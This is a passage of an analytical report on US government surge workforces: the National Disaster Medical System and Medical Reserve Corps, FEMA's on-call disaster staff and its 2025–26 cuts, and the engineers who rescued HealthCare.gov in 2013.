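- Pay. Members receive a federal salary set by their position, according to OH-1 DMAT, a medical team in Ohio. This may be less than a surgeon normally earns. ASPR's *USERRA Frequently Asked Questions* tells employers that they may make up the difference but do not have to.
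- Job protection. The Uniformed Services Employment and Reemployment Rights Act (USERRA) lets military reservists return to their jobs after service. A law signed on June 12, 2002 extended it to NDMS members, according to Mondaq's *New Law Extends Military Leave Protections to Intermittent Disaster Response Personnel*. It covers authorized training as well as deployments, and ASPR notes that employers may not discriminate against people for such service.
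- Liability. The Federal Tort Claims Act covers members while they work for the system. A patient who alleges malpractice generally has to sue the United States, not the doctor.
- Injury. Members qualify for federal workers' compensation. The U.S. Code (2018) bases it on 40 hours of federal pay a week, so a member who serves only two weeks a year doesn't receive a tiny benefit.
- Licenses. A member needs a valid license from one state, and the other states recognize it during federal service.

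These rules remove most of the legal reasons for a member to refuse a call, but the employer still has to cover a deployed nurse's shifts.

Federal cover also left a gap before teams were activated. *Assessing NDMS Response Team Readiness*, a 2002 study for HHS by Speers, Jaditz and colleagues, found that it generally did not extend to team training or to moving equipment in a warehouse. A paramedic who hurt their back loading supplies could lose their regular income and have no claim to compensation. Many teams had looked into buying insurance, but it could cost more than their whole annual budget.

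### One deployment, from request to return

A state that cannot cope asks the federal government for help. FEMA coordinates the federal response and assigns the medical work to HHS, which selects and activates the teams. Under the standards that Speers and colleagues examined, a medical assistance team then had eight hours to get its people and equipment to a point of departure, often a military base. It normally sent 35 people, who had to be able to work for 72 hours without new supplies and treat up to 250 patients a day. A separate management team was supposed to direct and resupply them. After returning home, the team had to count and restock its equipment.

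FEMA was slow to activate a medical team from Oregon during Hurricane Katrina, even though it ran the medical system itself at the time and did not need to hand the work to HHS. Louisiana's governor asked for a federal emergency declaration on August 27, 2005, the storm struck two days later, and FEMA activated the team on August 30. The team's own account of the mission is a main source for *The Decline of the National Disaster Medical System* (2005), by the minority staff of the House Committee on Government Reform.

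The team set out on August 31 with 35 people, but FEMA refused to fly its equipment, so two members stayed behind to escort it. The other 33 had to arrange their own travel to Houston and arrived over 18 hours. Colleagues already at the New Orleans airport told them they were urgently needed, but managers made them report to Baton Rouge first. An official there delayed them for nearly two hours and threatened to take them off the mission.

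The teams reached the airport on September 1. Their equipment arrived five days late, and until then they used outdated sets that lacked ventilators. Managers left urgent drug orders unfilled for four days because they wanted the requests by fax, and the teams had no fax machine. The Air Force and a private organization eventually brought the supplies. The mission ended on September 10, eleven days after activation.

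The system's planners had expected teams to start work 48 to 72 hours after a disaster, and the Oregon team arrived roughly on schedule, about three days after the storm. Appointing members in advance had worked, but the team lacked equipment and competent direction, so its members could do much less than they had trained for. The House staff quote little from FEMA's managers, who might have described some of these disputes differently. But team leaders from California and Washington State described similar shortages, and Bill Engler, who led the Washington team, recalled that "we were down to one meal a day."

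### Warnings before Katrina

HHS had known about many of these weaknesses for three years. In 2002, Speers and colleagues at the nonprofit CNA Corporation visited or spoke with every operational medical team. They compared what they heard with the records of the HHS office that then managed the system.

The office's records showed that none of the 28 teams assessed met the requirements to deploy, but 16 of the teams reported having the people and equipment for a full mission. The records showed only two teams with at least 90 percent of their equipment, while 23 teams said they had that much.

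This was partly because the office counted only federally owned equipment. One team had plenty of donated tents, but the office sent it more tents instead of what it lacked. The teams' accounts are also open to doubt, because members had joined in order to deploy and so had a reason to call themselves ready. Still, the teams were probably more accurate, since the two that sent the most people, from North Carolina and New Mexico, had both failed according to the office's records.

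The standards were also written for large deployments, which had become unusual. Between 1997 and 2002, teams sent groups of 30 or more people 31 times and smaller groups 256 times. A full team roster had to include 12 respiratory technicians, but the entire system had deployed no more than ten in three years. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, six large teams went to the World Trade Center with an average of 12.5 paramedics each, although the standard called for four.

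Command was the weakest part. The management team was a new mix of people on each mission and never trained with the medical teams it was supposed to direct. HHS had a long list of courses that its leaders should have taken, but most did not exist.

Managers also kept choosing the same medical teams and ignored their own rotation schedule. Several teams said one large deployment every 9 to 18 months was ideal. Members lost interest and left when deployments were less frequent, while more frequent deployments made it hard for teams to restock and to get time off from employers. Any reserve has difficulty sharing deployments evenly, because its managers naturally prefer people they have worked with before, and the others get less practice each time.

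The Democratic minority staff of the House Committee on Government Reform obtained this study and other internal documents, and extended the account to Hurricane Katrina. The staff had a political interest in criticizing the Bush administration, and in one place they made the decline look worse than it was. They wrote that officials had claimed 70 ready medical teams when only 29 were operational. The official figure of 70 covered every type of team, and officials gave 27 in the same testimony as the number of medical teams ready to deploy within hours.

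In 2003 the government moved the National Disaster Medical System from HHS to the new Department of Homeland Security, where its chief was four levels below the secretary. The annual budget stayed at $34 million, and $20 million of that went to other purposes. By 2005 the system had a third of its former staff. When it sent 35 medical teams to four hurricanes in 2004, nine teams reported missing or deficient equipment, and every equipment set that FEMA delivered directly was incomplete.

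Jeffrey Lowell, the department's senior medical adviser, warned in January 2005 that the system could no longer do what the government asked. He recommended $217 million in new funding for the following year, more than six times the existing budget. Lowell told the House staff that Michael Brown, FEMA's director, angrily rejected the findings and told him not to show them to the secretary. Less than eight months later, the management team at the New Orleans airport had two people instead of the usual 24 or more.

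The experts whom House staff interviewed wanted the system to have medical leadership, control over its supplies and stable funding. Congress returned the system to HHS in 2007, which gave it medical leadership and made it easier for the system to control its supplies, but it still lacks stable funding.

### A target of 6,290

The system ran short of people again in 2017, when hurricanes hit Texas, Florida, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. HHS had to rely on the military and other federal partners for medical staff. In June 2018 it set a target of 6,290 members, which GAO examined two years later.

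HHS had calculated its target by multiplying the number of existing teams of each of the five types by the number of positions per team. For example, 57 medical assistance teams with 85 positions each made 4,845. Each of these teams deploys 35 people, and the other 50 are spares. The target therefore assumed that about 41 percent of members would be able to come, and this single figure replaces all three shares in the headcount formula. Officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen the number of positions.

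Those teams had 2,703 members in December 2019, or about 47 per team. If 41 percent had answered a call, the average team would have sent about 20 people rather than 35.

The calculation also relied on an assumed number of teams, when that number was what HHS needed to determine. GAO found three omissions.

- Nationwide or simultaneous disasters. HHS had not estimated how many people it would need for a pandemic or for several hurricanes in one season, even though it had just been through such a season.
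- Patients with particular needs, such as children, pregnant women and the elderly. Officials replied that teams only stabilize patients and then move them elsewhere. But the agency's own budget request had described shortfalls in pediatric disaster care.
- Other federal responders. The Public Health Service has a uniformed corps, which at the time had 2,127 officers available to provide medical care in emergencies. HHS officials first said that they could not be sure these officers would deploy quickly, and later that the officers mostly did administrative work.

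Depending on which omission mattered most, the target could have been too low, too high or aimed at the wrong professions.

GAO also criticized the training. Officials considered in-person courses the most useful, but these cost more because HHS pays for members' travel and time. In fiscal year 2019, HHS ran 14 of the 22 courses in its catalog. It held none of the several sessions it had planned of an exercise in which medical teams practice deploying at short notice. Officials blamed the budget but had no documents showing how they had decided what to cut.

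HHS also did not know which courses worked. It sent an optional four-question survey to people who had attended in-person training or deployed, but none of the questions covered the quality of the training.

HHS agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations but objected to the references to COVID-19. It also complained that GAO gave no examples of training that put responders at risk. That complaint is partly fair, because GAO showed only that HHS couldn't tell whether its training was safe.

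### What has changed since

By May 2026 GAO had closed four of the five recommendations. The online courses now include a required evaluation, which staff review every quarter. HHS has a list of training priorities, and in August 2022 it gave more than 1,400 members hands-on training at a single event. In 2023 it produced a new target of 4,575, based on two hurricanes in sequence and ten years of past deployments.

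The new target is better reasoned than the old one, but it is based on two hurricanes in a row rather than a nationwide emergency. HHS also took account of its limited funds and its difficulty in hiring. Both are sensible to consider in a plan, but they don't affect how many doctors a disaster will require, so the target is partly an estimate of how many people the government can afford and hire.

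| | Members | Target | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | 3,667 | 6,290 | 58% |
| March 2026 | 3,569 | 4,575 | 78% |

The system is much closer to its staffing target than it was in 2019, but only because the target was lowered. It now has 98 fewer members.

The recommendation that remains open is for HHS to fill the gap. HHS officials still say they need 4,575 people, but they stopped hiring because they lacked money. In December 2023 they told GAO that for several years they had been able to pay for NDMS training only from supplemental funds, which Congress provides on top of the normal budget, usually after a disaster. A reserve that depends on such funds will tend to train its members just after they were needed. The members legally remain intermittent federal employees.

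### When every hospital needs its own staff

In its reply to GAO, HHS argued that a pandemic is outside the system's main purpose. It said its COVID-19 plans had not included the system's members because they should fight a pandemic in their civilian jobs.

The reserve and the hospitals draw on the same pool of people. A hurricane fills hospitals in only one region, so a nurse from Ohio who deploys to Florida goes where she is needed more. In a pandemic, the Ohio hospital may be as short of nurses as the Florida one. Sending her to Florida then gives the country no additional nurses, and it loses the days she spends traveling.

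The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale in every disaster. Speers and colleagues were told repeatedly that managers tried not to activate teams near the scene, because their members would already be busy in local hospitals and ambulance services. But managers did not always follow this rule under pressure. In an August 2002 exercise that simulated a smallpox outbreak in Miami, they first chose three teams from Florida.

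*Joint Review of National Disaster Medical System (NDMS), Consolidated Report of Recommendations* (2008), a draft that the nonprofit MITRE prepared for HHS, warned that many separate emergency plans might depend on the same inadequate resources. A hospital, a state and the federal government could each be counting on the same nurse. Planners can easily miss this overlap because each sees only one plan. In June 2019 Congress ordered HHS, together with three other departments, to review the system's surge capacity and its available intermittent workforce. The U.S. Code set a 180-day deadline, which fell in December, just before the pandemic.

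When COVID-19 arrived, HHS used the reserve anyway, deploying about 1,200 members by March 27, 2020, according to GAO. That number equaled roughly a third of the membership three months earlier. Some helped move Americans from two cruise ships with infected passengers, the *Diamond Princess* in Japan and the *Grand Princess* in California, to quarantine sites in the United States.

This early deployment is consistent with the department's argument. Most American hospitals were not yet full in February and March, so employers could still spare the members, and no hospital had the job of evacuating cruise ships. The figure shows that HHS could mobilize a large share of the reserve within weeks. It is weak evidence of what happened once hospitals across the country filled up, and GAO did not assess the system's performance in the pandemic.

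A reserve that shares its staff with hospitals is less useful in a nationwide emergency, but it can still save lives. Outbreaks peak at different times in different places, so staff can move from a quiet region to a busy one, as long as they can return before the outbreak reaches their own hospital. Some clinicians also have jobs that an emergency does not make busier. A Public Health Service officer with a desk job at the Food and Drug Administration can deploy without leaving a hospital short of staff, and officers from that service worked in nursing facilities and field hospitals during the pandemic. HHS could reduce the overlap by recruiting more such clinicians and by recording how badly each member's employer would need them in different emergencies.

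### The Medical Reserve Corps

Volunteers can do many of the jobs that hospital staff have no time for. The Medical Reserve Corps is a network of about 700 local volunteer units, whose members include people with and without medical training. Each unit has a sponsor, often a health department. ASPR oversees the network and provides some money and training, but local or state officials decide when to call the volunteers.

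More than 80 percent of the units deployed volunteers against COVID-19 in 2020. For a review published in April 2025, GAO interviewed unit leaders and coordinators in six states and Puerto Rico. Volunteers there staffed call centers, traced contacts, and ran testing and vaccination sites. One volunteer worked at 70 vaccination clinics. Leaders in four of the seven places said that some of this work, such as mass vaccination, would have been impossible without volunteers. These leaders were describing their own programs and were not a representative sample, but a health department with a few dozen employees probably could not have staffed such clinics alone.

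The volunteers were also useful when disasters overlapped. During the Omicron wave in late 2021, units in Colorado switched from pandemic work to helping people who had fled wildfires. Their leaders said this was fairly easy because the units were already active and everyone knew the procedures. Units in Hawaii, by contrast, filled their pandemic posts first when Hurricane Douglas approached in 2020, and sent whoever was left to the storm shelters.

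The corps can grow much faster than the federal reserve, but it shrinks just as fast.

| Unit | Before the pandemic | At the height | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | 35 | about 85 | 45 |
| Illinois | 200 | about 2,000 | about 220 |

Unit leaders gave several reasons for the losses. Many volunteers had returned to their regular jobs, and some were interested only in another emergency on the same scale. Units had also reinstated certain compulsory courses that they had waived during the crisis. The waiver helped them grow quickly, but some volunteers had missed that training.

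ASPR could not track these changes because its figures were unreliable. Units must update their volunteer numbers every 90 days, but in July 2024, 540 of 748 units had no recorded date for their last update. Of the 678 units that reported volunteers in every year from 2020 to 2023, 281 gave the same number each time, during a period when some units grew tenfold and shrank again. ASPR could not say whether those 281 units' numbers had really stayed the same.

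Of the 21 unit leaders who answered GAO's questions, 11 said their listed figures were wrong, and 16 had not updated them every quarter over the past year. Twelve did not know that quarterly updates were required. For many leaders, the corps was only part of a larger job, and the reporting system sent them no reminders. GAO did not publish a national total because it judged the data too unreliable.

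ASPR also requires its regional staff to assess every unit each year. These visits should have caught the errors, but staff shortages and the pandemic had interrupted them. By February 2025 HHS had introduced a new way for units to confirm their numbers and had asked GAO to close the recommendation, but GAO wanted to see documents first.

Funding for the corps has followed the same pattern as funding for the federal teams. Units can normally compete for awards of $5,000 or $10,000. In 2021 Congress provided $100 million in pandemic relief, and in 2023 HHS used half of it for awards of $376,000 to $2.5 million to 33 states and other jurisdictions. Some used the money to hire staff. Leaders in two of the places GAO studied said they might not be able to keep those employees once the money ran out.

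## FEMA's on-call disaster workforce

The National Disaster Medical System covers only the medical part of a federal disaster response. FEMA's staff move supplies, help survivors apply for aid and pay for rebuilding. FEMA had about 21,000 employees in April 2026, nearly six times as many people as the medical reserve, but very few of them may be available when a new disaster strikes. GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series* reports that nine of the 2,585 members of the FEMA group that helps survivors apply for aid were available on November 1, 2024, a few weeks after Hurricanes Helene and Milton.

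### Employees and cadres

FEMA combines a standing corps with a reserve.

- Permanent employees run the agency from day to day and join disaster responses when needed. There were almost 5,100 of them in June 2024.
- Members of the Cadre of On-Call Response and Recovery Employees (CORE) serve renewable terms of two to four years. Despite the name, they work full time. They numbered 9,808 in April 2026.
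- Reservists hold two-year appointments and work only when FEMA calls them. They must be able to leave on 24 hours' notice, and FEMA can dismiss anyone who refuses three deployments in a year without good reason. There were 6,674 in April 2026.

FEMA can also hire residents of the disaster area for 120 days at a time. It hired 4,095 of them between August and November 2017.

Staff who deploy belong to a cadre, a group that does one kind of work, such as logistics or aid to individuals. FEMA had 23 cadres until it merged two in 2026. A policy analyst at headquarters may work as a logistics specialist during disasters.

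Managers in the field normally request a job title and a level of proficiency, not a particular person. Software then searches for available people who match, giving priority to those who have gone longest without a deployment. If one person refuses, the request goes to the next. This is fairer than the medical reserve's old habit of calling the same teams repeatedly, but it works only if the database correctly records who can do which job.

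### Hurricane Maria and the people who said no

Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria struck within about a month of each other in 2017. When Maria made landfall, 18 of the 23 cadres had 25 percent or less of their staff available, according to GAO's *FEMA Disaster Workforce* (2020). FEMA counts staff as available if they are not already deployed or in training, have no absence planned in the next 30 days, and face no administrative obstacle or restriction on where they can go.

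Of the people who were available, 30 percent refused to deploy for Hurricane Harvey, 43 percent for Irma and 48 percent for Maria. The refusal rate was below 30 percent for only one of eight major disasters in 2017 and 2018, the California wildfires of December 2017, when it was 18 percent.

Under the headcount formula, if a cadre of 1,000 people has 25 percent of its staff available and 48 percent of those refuse, it can send 130. This is only an illustration, because GAO did not publish refusal rates for each cadre.

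FEMA officials blamed the refusals to deploy for Maria partly on harsh conditions in Puerto Rico and on fatigue from the two earlier storms. Some permanent employees had also not kept their availability up to date. Reservists had another reason to refuse, because no law protected their ordinary jobs while they were away. Members of the medical reserve had received that protection in 2002, but Congress did not extend it to FEMA's reservists until 2022.

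FEMA deployed 14,684 people at the peak of the 2017 season, almost three times the 2016 peak. But in October 2017, more than half of its staff were working in roles FEMA had not designated them as qualified to fill, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Report Says Lack of Staff, Resources, Planning Hurt FEMA’s 2017 Disaster* (2018). Chris Currie, who directs GAO's work on disasters, told reporters that by the time of Hurricane Maria "they were down to the bottom of the barrel."

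### Qualified on paper

FEMA's qualification system dates from 2012. Each employee gets a task book that lists the training and practical tasks for a position. An experienced colleague, called a coach-and-evaluator, watches the employee perform the tasks and signs off on each one. The cadre's managers then review the application, and a board also reviews candidates for more senior positions.

To find out how well this worked, GAO held 17 focus groups with 129 people, chosen at random from several categories of staff who had deployed in 2017. Supervisors met separately from other staff so that everyone could speak freely. GAO left the three groups of local hires out of this part of the analysis because they did not use the system consistently.

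In all 14 remaining groups, participants described colleagues who were officially qualified but could not do the job. In ten groups, they also described unqualified colleagues who could. Participants in only two groups described qualified status as a reliable guide. Managers at one field office said they had 20 qualified staff who could not perform basic tasks, such as getting into the program's information system.

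Incentives help explain this, because reservists got a raise when they qualified and managers had targets for the share of their staff who were qualified. One supervisor admitted signing off on tasks that an employee could not perform well. FEMA later sent the employee to a smaller disaster as the only person responsible for her area of work, and she was unable to do it. Capable people could also remain unqualified because they had no coach or because classes were full. At the start of deployments in 2017 and 2018, 36 percent of staff had nobody assigned to coach and evaluate them.

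Focus groups cannot show how common these failures were. A group counts as reporting the problem even if only one member had a bad experience, and people tend to remember a colleague whose work they had to redo. But complaints came from every group, about half of GAO's 29 interviews with field and regional managers raised the same problem, and headquarters acknowledged it, so the label seems to have been a poor guide to skill. That makes the October 2017 figure harder to interpret, because some of the "unqualified" people may have been good at their jobs, while some of the others were not.

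### Why so few people are free

The share of FEMA's main field staff available at the start of hurricane season fell by almost two-thirds between 2022 and 2025.

| Start of hurricane season | Share available |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% |
| 2022 | 34% |
| 2023 | 24% |
| 2024 | 17% |
| 2025 | 12% |

FEMA's work on a disaster can last for years. In June 2025 it had 710 open disaster and emergency declarations, up from 495 in July 2022, and 91 of them still had support in the field. FEMA therefore often has to take people from an old disaster to staff a new one. After Hurricane Helene, one regional office sent 75 percent of its employees to Virginia, pulling some of them off other recoveries.

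The number of disasters only partly explains staff availability, and their size presumably matters too. Between January and June 2024, availability halved from 35 to 17 percent, while the number of declarations with field support rose only from 73 to 82.

Low availability can also mean that FEMA is making full use of its people. Availability reached its low of 4 percent in November 2024, after FEMA had deployed 13,500 employees to Hurricanes Helene and Milton. The danger is that another disaster may come before they are free again.

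FEMA also began fiscal year 2022 with 35 percent fewer disaster staff than its target, about 11,400 people against 17,670, according to GAO's *FEMA Disaster Workforce* (2023). Part of the gap came from a higher target. Against the fiscal 2020 target of 16,195, the same staff would have been about 30 percent short.

Burnout and resignations account for much of the rest. The disaster workforce lost more than 2,600 people, or 20 percent, during fiscal year 2020, when the pandemic removed the quiet months between hurricane seasons. "The workforce structure has not been transformed," Currie told a congressional hearing covered by Defense One (2022), and he described the staff as tired. Some experienced reservists had left years earlier, after FEMA required them to deploy for more days and moved many of them to lower positions.

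Pay rules discourage repeated service at the agencies that work alongside FEMA. Many federal employees face an annual cap on premium pay, which includes overtime, so responders who reach it have less financial reason to deploy again. The US Army Corps of Engineers estimated that 10 percent of its response staff would reach the cap before the 2025 hurricane season began. After the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency removed household hazardous materials in 30 days, a job that officials said would normally take two to four months. Many of its responders burned out or reached the cap within months.

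Hiring alone would not solve the problem. The cadre that had nine people available in November 2024 had been at 89 percent of its staffing target three years earlier. Currie and Craig Fugate, a former head of FEMA, proposed at the hearing that FEMA close out old disasters faster. This is promising because it would free experienced people without new hiring.

### Borrowed staff

When FEMA runs out of its own staff, it can call on the Surge Capacity Force, a roster of volunteers from other federal agencies. Congress created it after Hurricane Katrina. Volunteers usually serve for up to 45 days, and FEMA assigns each one to a cadre based on their skills.

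In 2017 FEMA used 2,740 volunteers from elsewhere in its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). DHS also opened the volunteer force to agencies outside DHS for the first time, which added 1,323 people. The number of volunteers has since fallen. About 1,290 served after Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. According to GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026), FEMA expected to have 600 available for the 2025 hurricane season and only about 240 for 2026, or about 3 percent of the 7,600 names on the roster.

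FEMA had planned to use the force to fill gaps left by its own departing staff, but the agencies that supply the volunteers were cutting their workforces at the same time. FEMA lost its own people and its backup for the same reason, much as a pandemic leaves both hospitals and the medical reserve short of nurses.

Borrowed staff are also often poorly prepared. After Helene, FEMA sent some of its own grant managers and other office staff to do unfamiliar disaster work. Those who helped survivors apply for aid often had to pass cases to experienced colleagues, and by December 2024 about 500,000 such applications were waiting. These were FEMA employees, so their difficulties are not direct evidence of how well the outside volunteers performed. But an airport security officer or a Treasury employee would probably find the work at least as hard.

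In April 2025 FEMA reissued its policy "Every Employee is an Emergency Manager", which gives nearly all its full-time staff a disaster role and requires them to train for it. Some regional officials said that reviewing everyone's roles had helped them identify missing skills. The policy increases the number of deployable people on paper, but GAO found that FEMA had not assessed whether it would provide enough capacity.

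### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

FEMA's staff had been growing until the Trump administration froze hiring in January 2025 and offered employees incentives to leave.

| Staff | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | October 2025 to mid-May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number | 23,863 | 25,134 | 21,742 |
| Hired | 4,275 | 2,907 | 134 |
| Left | 2,791 | 4,321 | 2,545 |

The losses were heaviest among senior executives. FEMA normally has 95 to 100 of them, and 58 left in the year to January 2026, compared with about 13 in a typical year. One of the 58 had deployed to more than 210 events.

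In January 2026 FEMA also stopped renewing the terms of some CORE employees. By May it was offering new terms to 148 of them, and 94 had accepted. The agency lost months of work from trained people it later decided it needed.

DHS had also asked FEMA for a staffing plan. FEMA's offices recommended keeping about 23,000 people, but the plan FEMA submitted in December 2025 proposed 11,383. GAO found no evidence that FEMA had based that number on an analysis of its work, or that anyone had studied how the earlier cuts would affect disaster response. FEMA had withdrawn its strategic plan in May 2025 because, according to an internal memo, the plan's goals had no connection to the White House's priorities or to FEMA's mission. FEMA had also suspended its staffing targets, less than two years after setting the cadre growth targets that GAO had recommended in 2023.

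Officials told GAO they were waiting for advice from the FEMA Review Council, which the president had set up in January 2025, and that without it they were "wandering around in the dark". DHS agreed that FEMA needed a strategic plan and a workforce analysis, but said work on them would start only after the Senate confirmed a new administrator.

A law passed after Katrina forbids the homeland security secretary to reduce FEMA's capabilities substantially. Unions, nonprofits and local governments sued, and in September 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Trump administration's plan to halve FEMA's workforce violated Congress's protections for the agency (Williams, 2026, *Judge rules Trump administration plan to cut FEMA workforce in half*). Markwayne Mullin, the secretary, continued to defend a smaller FEMA, arguing that investment in technology would let it operate with fewer people (Heckman,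 2026, *DHS secretary defends smaller FEMA workforce after judge challenges 50% staffing cut*). Better software could plausibly speed up aid applications, which take up much of FEMA's time, but it is much less clear that it could replace experienced field leaders.

The effect of the cuts is still hard to judge. After floods killed more than 130 people in Texas in July 2025, survivors faced long waits and unanswered calls. But FEMA officials said they had reduced call center support earlier that year because demand had fallen. One flood also cannot show how the smaller agency would handle two big hurricanes in two weeks.

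### Moving responsibility to the states

The administration also wants FEMA to do less. A March 2025 executive order made it federal policy for state and local governments to play a larger part in preparing for disasters. In May 2026 the Review Council recommended giving those governments much of the responsibility for disaster response, according to NOTUS's *FEMA Cut Staff Without Planning for Future Work, Watchdog Says*.

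There is a reasonable case for having states handle more of the smaller disasters. Local governments already respond first, and federal help is supposed to be for disasters beyond a state's means. FEMA would have fewer open declarations and more people free for catastrophes, which would address the main cause of its low staff availability.

But states differ greatly in what they can do. The change may be easier for Florida than for almost any other state, according to Inside Climate News' *FEMA Downsizing Exacerbates Longstanding Problems, Imperils Disaster Response, Federal Watchdog Says*. A state that has a major disaster once in twenty years would have to keep specialists it rarely used, while a national workforce can send the same person to Florida one year and California the next.

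The order of the changes is a more immediate problem. The Review Council's report says its proposals require new laws and regulations and will probably take time, and it recommends a review of how many staff FEMA needs. By August 2026, FEMA had already lost thousands of employees, while its legal duty to respond had not changed.

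## Government digital teams after the HealthCare.gov failure

FEMA and the National Disaster Medical System often have too few people free, but they have members to call. When HealthCare.gov, the US government's new health insurance website, failed in October 2013, no agency had a reserve of software engineers. The White House found a handful through personal contacts, and they and the website's own staff got it working in about six weeks. The government then set up a permanent team, the US Digital Service, to help other agencies with their systems. In January 2025 President Trump made that team the home of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), and it is unclear how much of the team's original ability remains.

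### The launch

HealthCare.gov is where people buy private health insurance in states without their own marketplace. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), part of HHS, managed the project, and contractors wrote the software. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), which interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors, found that the project had no clear leader and that managers had become resistant to bad news. GAO's *Healthcare.gov* (2014) also criticized CMS for ineffective planning and oversight. Five days before the launch, tests showed that the site could handle far fewer simultaneous users than planned, and CMS asked a contractor to double the computing capacity within 72 hours.

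The site opened on October 1 to 250,000 simultaneous users. It began to fail within two hours, and only six people chose a plan that day. Officials blamed the traffic, which was five times what they had expected, but the site had deeper faults. Every visitor had to pass through a system that created accounts and checked identities. QSSI, the company that built the system, said it had not known that every visitor would have to use it and had underestimated the capacity needed. The bottleneck also hid worse problems in the main software, because the programmers sent to fix those had to pass through the same system.

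CMS sent extra staff to the lead contractor's offices within days, but nobody could see the whole system. Each contractor monitored its own part, and separate command centers in Virginia and Maryland had no common leader. A 16-day government shutdown, which began on the day of the launch, cut the key CMS offices to about a third of their normal staff. It also kept outside helpers from starting, according to Smith (2023), an engineer who joined the rescue. *Obama's Trauma Team* (Brill 2014), a magazine account based largely on interviews with the rescuers and the White House, reports that on October 17 only three in ten visitors could get onto the site and President Obama was thinking of scrapping it.

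### Recruiting by telephone

Todd Park, the White House chief technology officer, was calling engineers by October 11. He reached Gabriel Burt and Mikey Dickerson, who had built software for Obama's 2012 campaign, and Burt recruited Smith, who had worked for the Democratic National Committee. Jeff Zients, the business executive the president had chosen to lead the repair, asked a venture capitalist for names and got Mike Abbott, who had rescued Twitter's technology. Ryan Panchadsaram had already joined the government through the Presidential Innovation Fellows, a program Park had started to bring in technologists for specific projects.

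This method brought in excellent people quickly, but a government cannot count on it because it relied on a president whose campaign had employed unusually good programmers. Brill also points out that hiring campaign veterans to run the original launch would have led to complaints of cronyism.

The White House also had to improvise a way to employ the engineers. They offered to work for free, but officials told them that government rules did not allow volunteers to stay for any sustained period. QSSI therefore hired them by the hour, for what Dickerson called a fraction of his pay at Google. This put the people whom the White House had asked to judge the contractors' work on a contractor's payroll. As contract staff, they had no formal authority over federal employees, but Zients and CMS managers did. Everyone the inspector general interviewed about the period said there were few if any disputes,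 despite this arrangement and the many managers and advisers involved.

Smith took Park's call on October 16 and was at the White House at 7:15 a.m. on October 18. He and the others made their first real contribution around midnight, about two and a half days after the call, which would be a good response time for any reserve. But it was the eighteenth day after the launch, and most of the delay came before anyone called the engineers. Officials did not understand how bad the problem was, and then the shutdown delayed them further. A list of willing engineers would have helped little with either. Good technical staff close to the decision-makers might have recognized the trouble sooner. Park was one such person, but two former White House staff members told Brill that he had been kept out of the planning meetings.

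### Six weeks of repairs

The group spent October 18 visiting HHS, CMS and the contractors. They kept asking what was wrong with the site and how the staff knew. The staff mostly could not answer because they had no live measurements of the system, not even of server load.

Late that night the group proposed putting New Relic, a commercial monitoring program, on some of the servers immediately, without going through the slow official release process. CMS turned out to own licenses for it already, so the outsiders brought no technology that the agency lacked. A CMS manager approved the exception, and within moments a screen on the wall showed how long requests took and how many failed. The outsiders knew which measurements mattered and were willing to ask for an exception, and a permanent official had the power to grant it.

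The measurements soon led to an easy improvement. The site searched its main database every time it needed information, whereas busy websites keep the most requested items in a faster store called a cache. On October 22 the team began caching data, and page load time fell from eight seconds to two that evening. The next day they told Zients that they could repair the site by the end of November without starting over.

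From October 24, Dickerson held meetings at 10:00 a.m. and 6:30 p.m. every day. His posted rules were that meetings were for solving problems, not shifting blame, that the people who knew most should talk, whatever their rank, and that everyone should focus on problems that could do harm in the next day or two. When an engineer admitted that he had probably caused an outage, Dickerson asked for a round of applause.

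CMS moved the scattered command centers into one building in Maryland and assigned work by skill, regardless of employer. It also hired QSSI as systems integrator to coordinate all the other companies, a job CMS had been trying to do itself.

Progress was uneven. Two equipment failures in late October took the site down for 24 and 36 hours by the inspector general's count, or 37 and 40 hours by Brill's. In November a hurried patch gave applicants identification numbers with the wrong number of digits. Still, the site improved greatly overall. The share of time the site worked comes from CMS's own progress report, and the other figures are from Brill.

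| Measure | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Time to load a page | 8 seconds (before October 22) | 2 seconds (that evening) |
| Share of time the site worked | 42% (early November) | Over 90% (end of November) |
| Clicks that produced an error | 6% (October) | 0.5% (December 1) |
| Software releases | 3 or 4 (October) | 25 (November) |
| Enrollments | 26,794 (all of October) | 129,000 (December 23 alone) |

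Because an application takes many clicks, an applicant's chance of hitting an error was higher than the error rate for a single click. If errors occurred at random, someone who clicked 16 times in October had a 63 percent chance of hitting at least one (1 − 0.94¹⁶). By December the chance was about 8 percent.

The inspector general and Brill disagree about how many users the repaired site could handle, but both say it worked for most people by December 1. By the end of March 2014, 5.4 million people had chosen a plan through the federal marketplace.

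### What the permanent staff supplied

Brill attributes the rescue mainly to the outsiders and writes that CMS was improving the site only by chance before they arrived. The inspector general credits CMS and its contractors with starting repairs at once and describes the recovery as a joint effort. One CMS official said, "CMS didn't need a technological surge, we needed an organizational surge."

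These contributions are hard to separate because new leaders, engineers, monitoring tools and computers all arrived within a few weeks. The best evidence of the outsiders' technical skill is caching, a single change after which the site sped up within hours. But dozens of the contractors' own engineers worked on the more than 400 bug fixes, and progress accelerated in mid-November, once another contractor had added enough computing capacity.

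The outsiders also relied on CMS's policy staff to tell them what the software was supposed to do. The staff sat with the programmers and explained the insurance rules, which determine who qualifies for help and what each error message should mean. CMS officials bought the monitoring tools and ordered replacements for key parts of the site in case the repairs failed. In January 2014 they replaced the lead contractor, using an expedited contract without full competition. CMS also added thousands of call center operators to help people who could not use the site.

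Extra people did not always help. In September CMS had filled the contractors' offices with staff from elsewhere, some of whom knew nothing about the program, and the inspector general found that they were poorly prepared to contribute quickly. Zients could add as many engineers as he liked, but repair time does not fall in proportion to the number of programmers.

The rescue was also expensive and incomplete. The estimated value of six key contracts rose from $464 million to $824 million by early 2014, though some of the increase reflected new requirements. The replacement contract grew from $91 million to more than $175 million by June, according to GAO. In February 2014 the marketplace still could not resolve 2.6 million of the 2.9 million cases in which it had failed to verify an applicant's information.

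Burt had packed for two or three days and got home seven weeks later. Some CMS staff later left the agency or moved to other programs to escape the strain.

### The US Digital Service and its relatives

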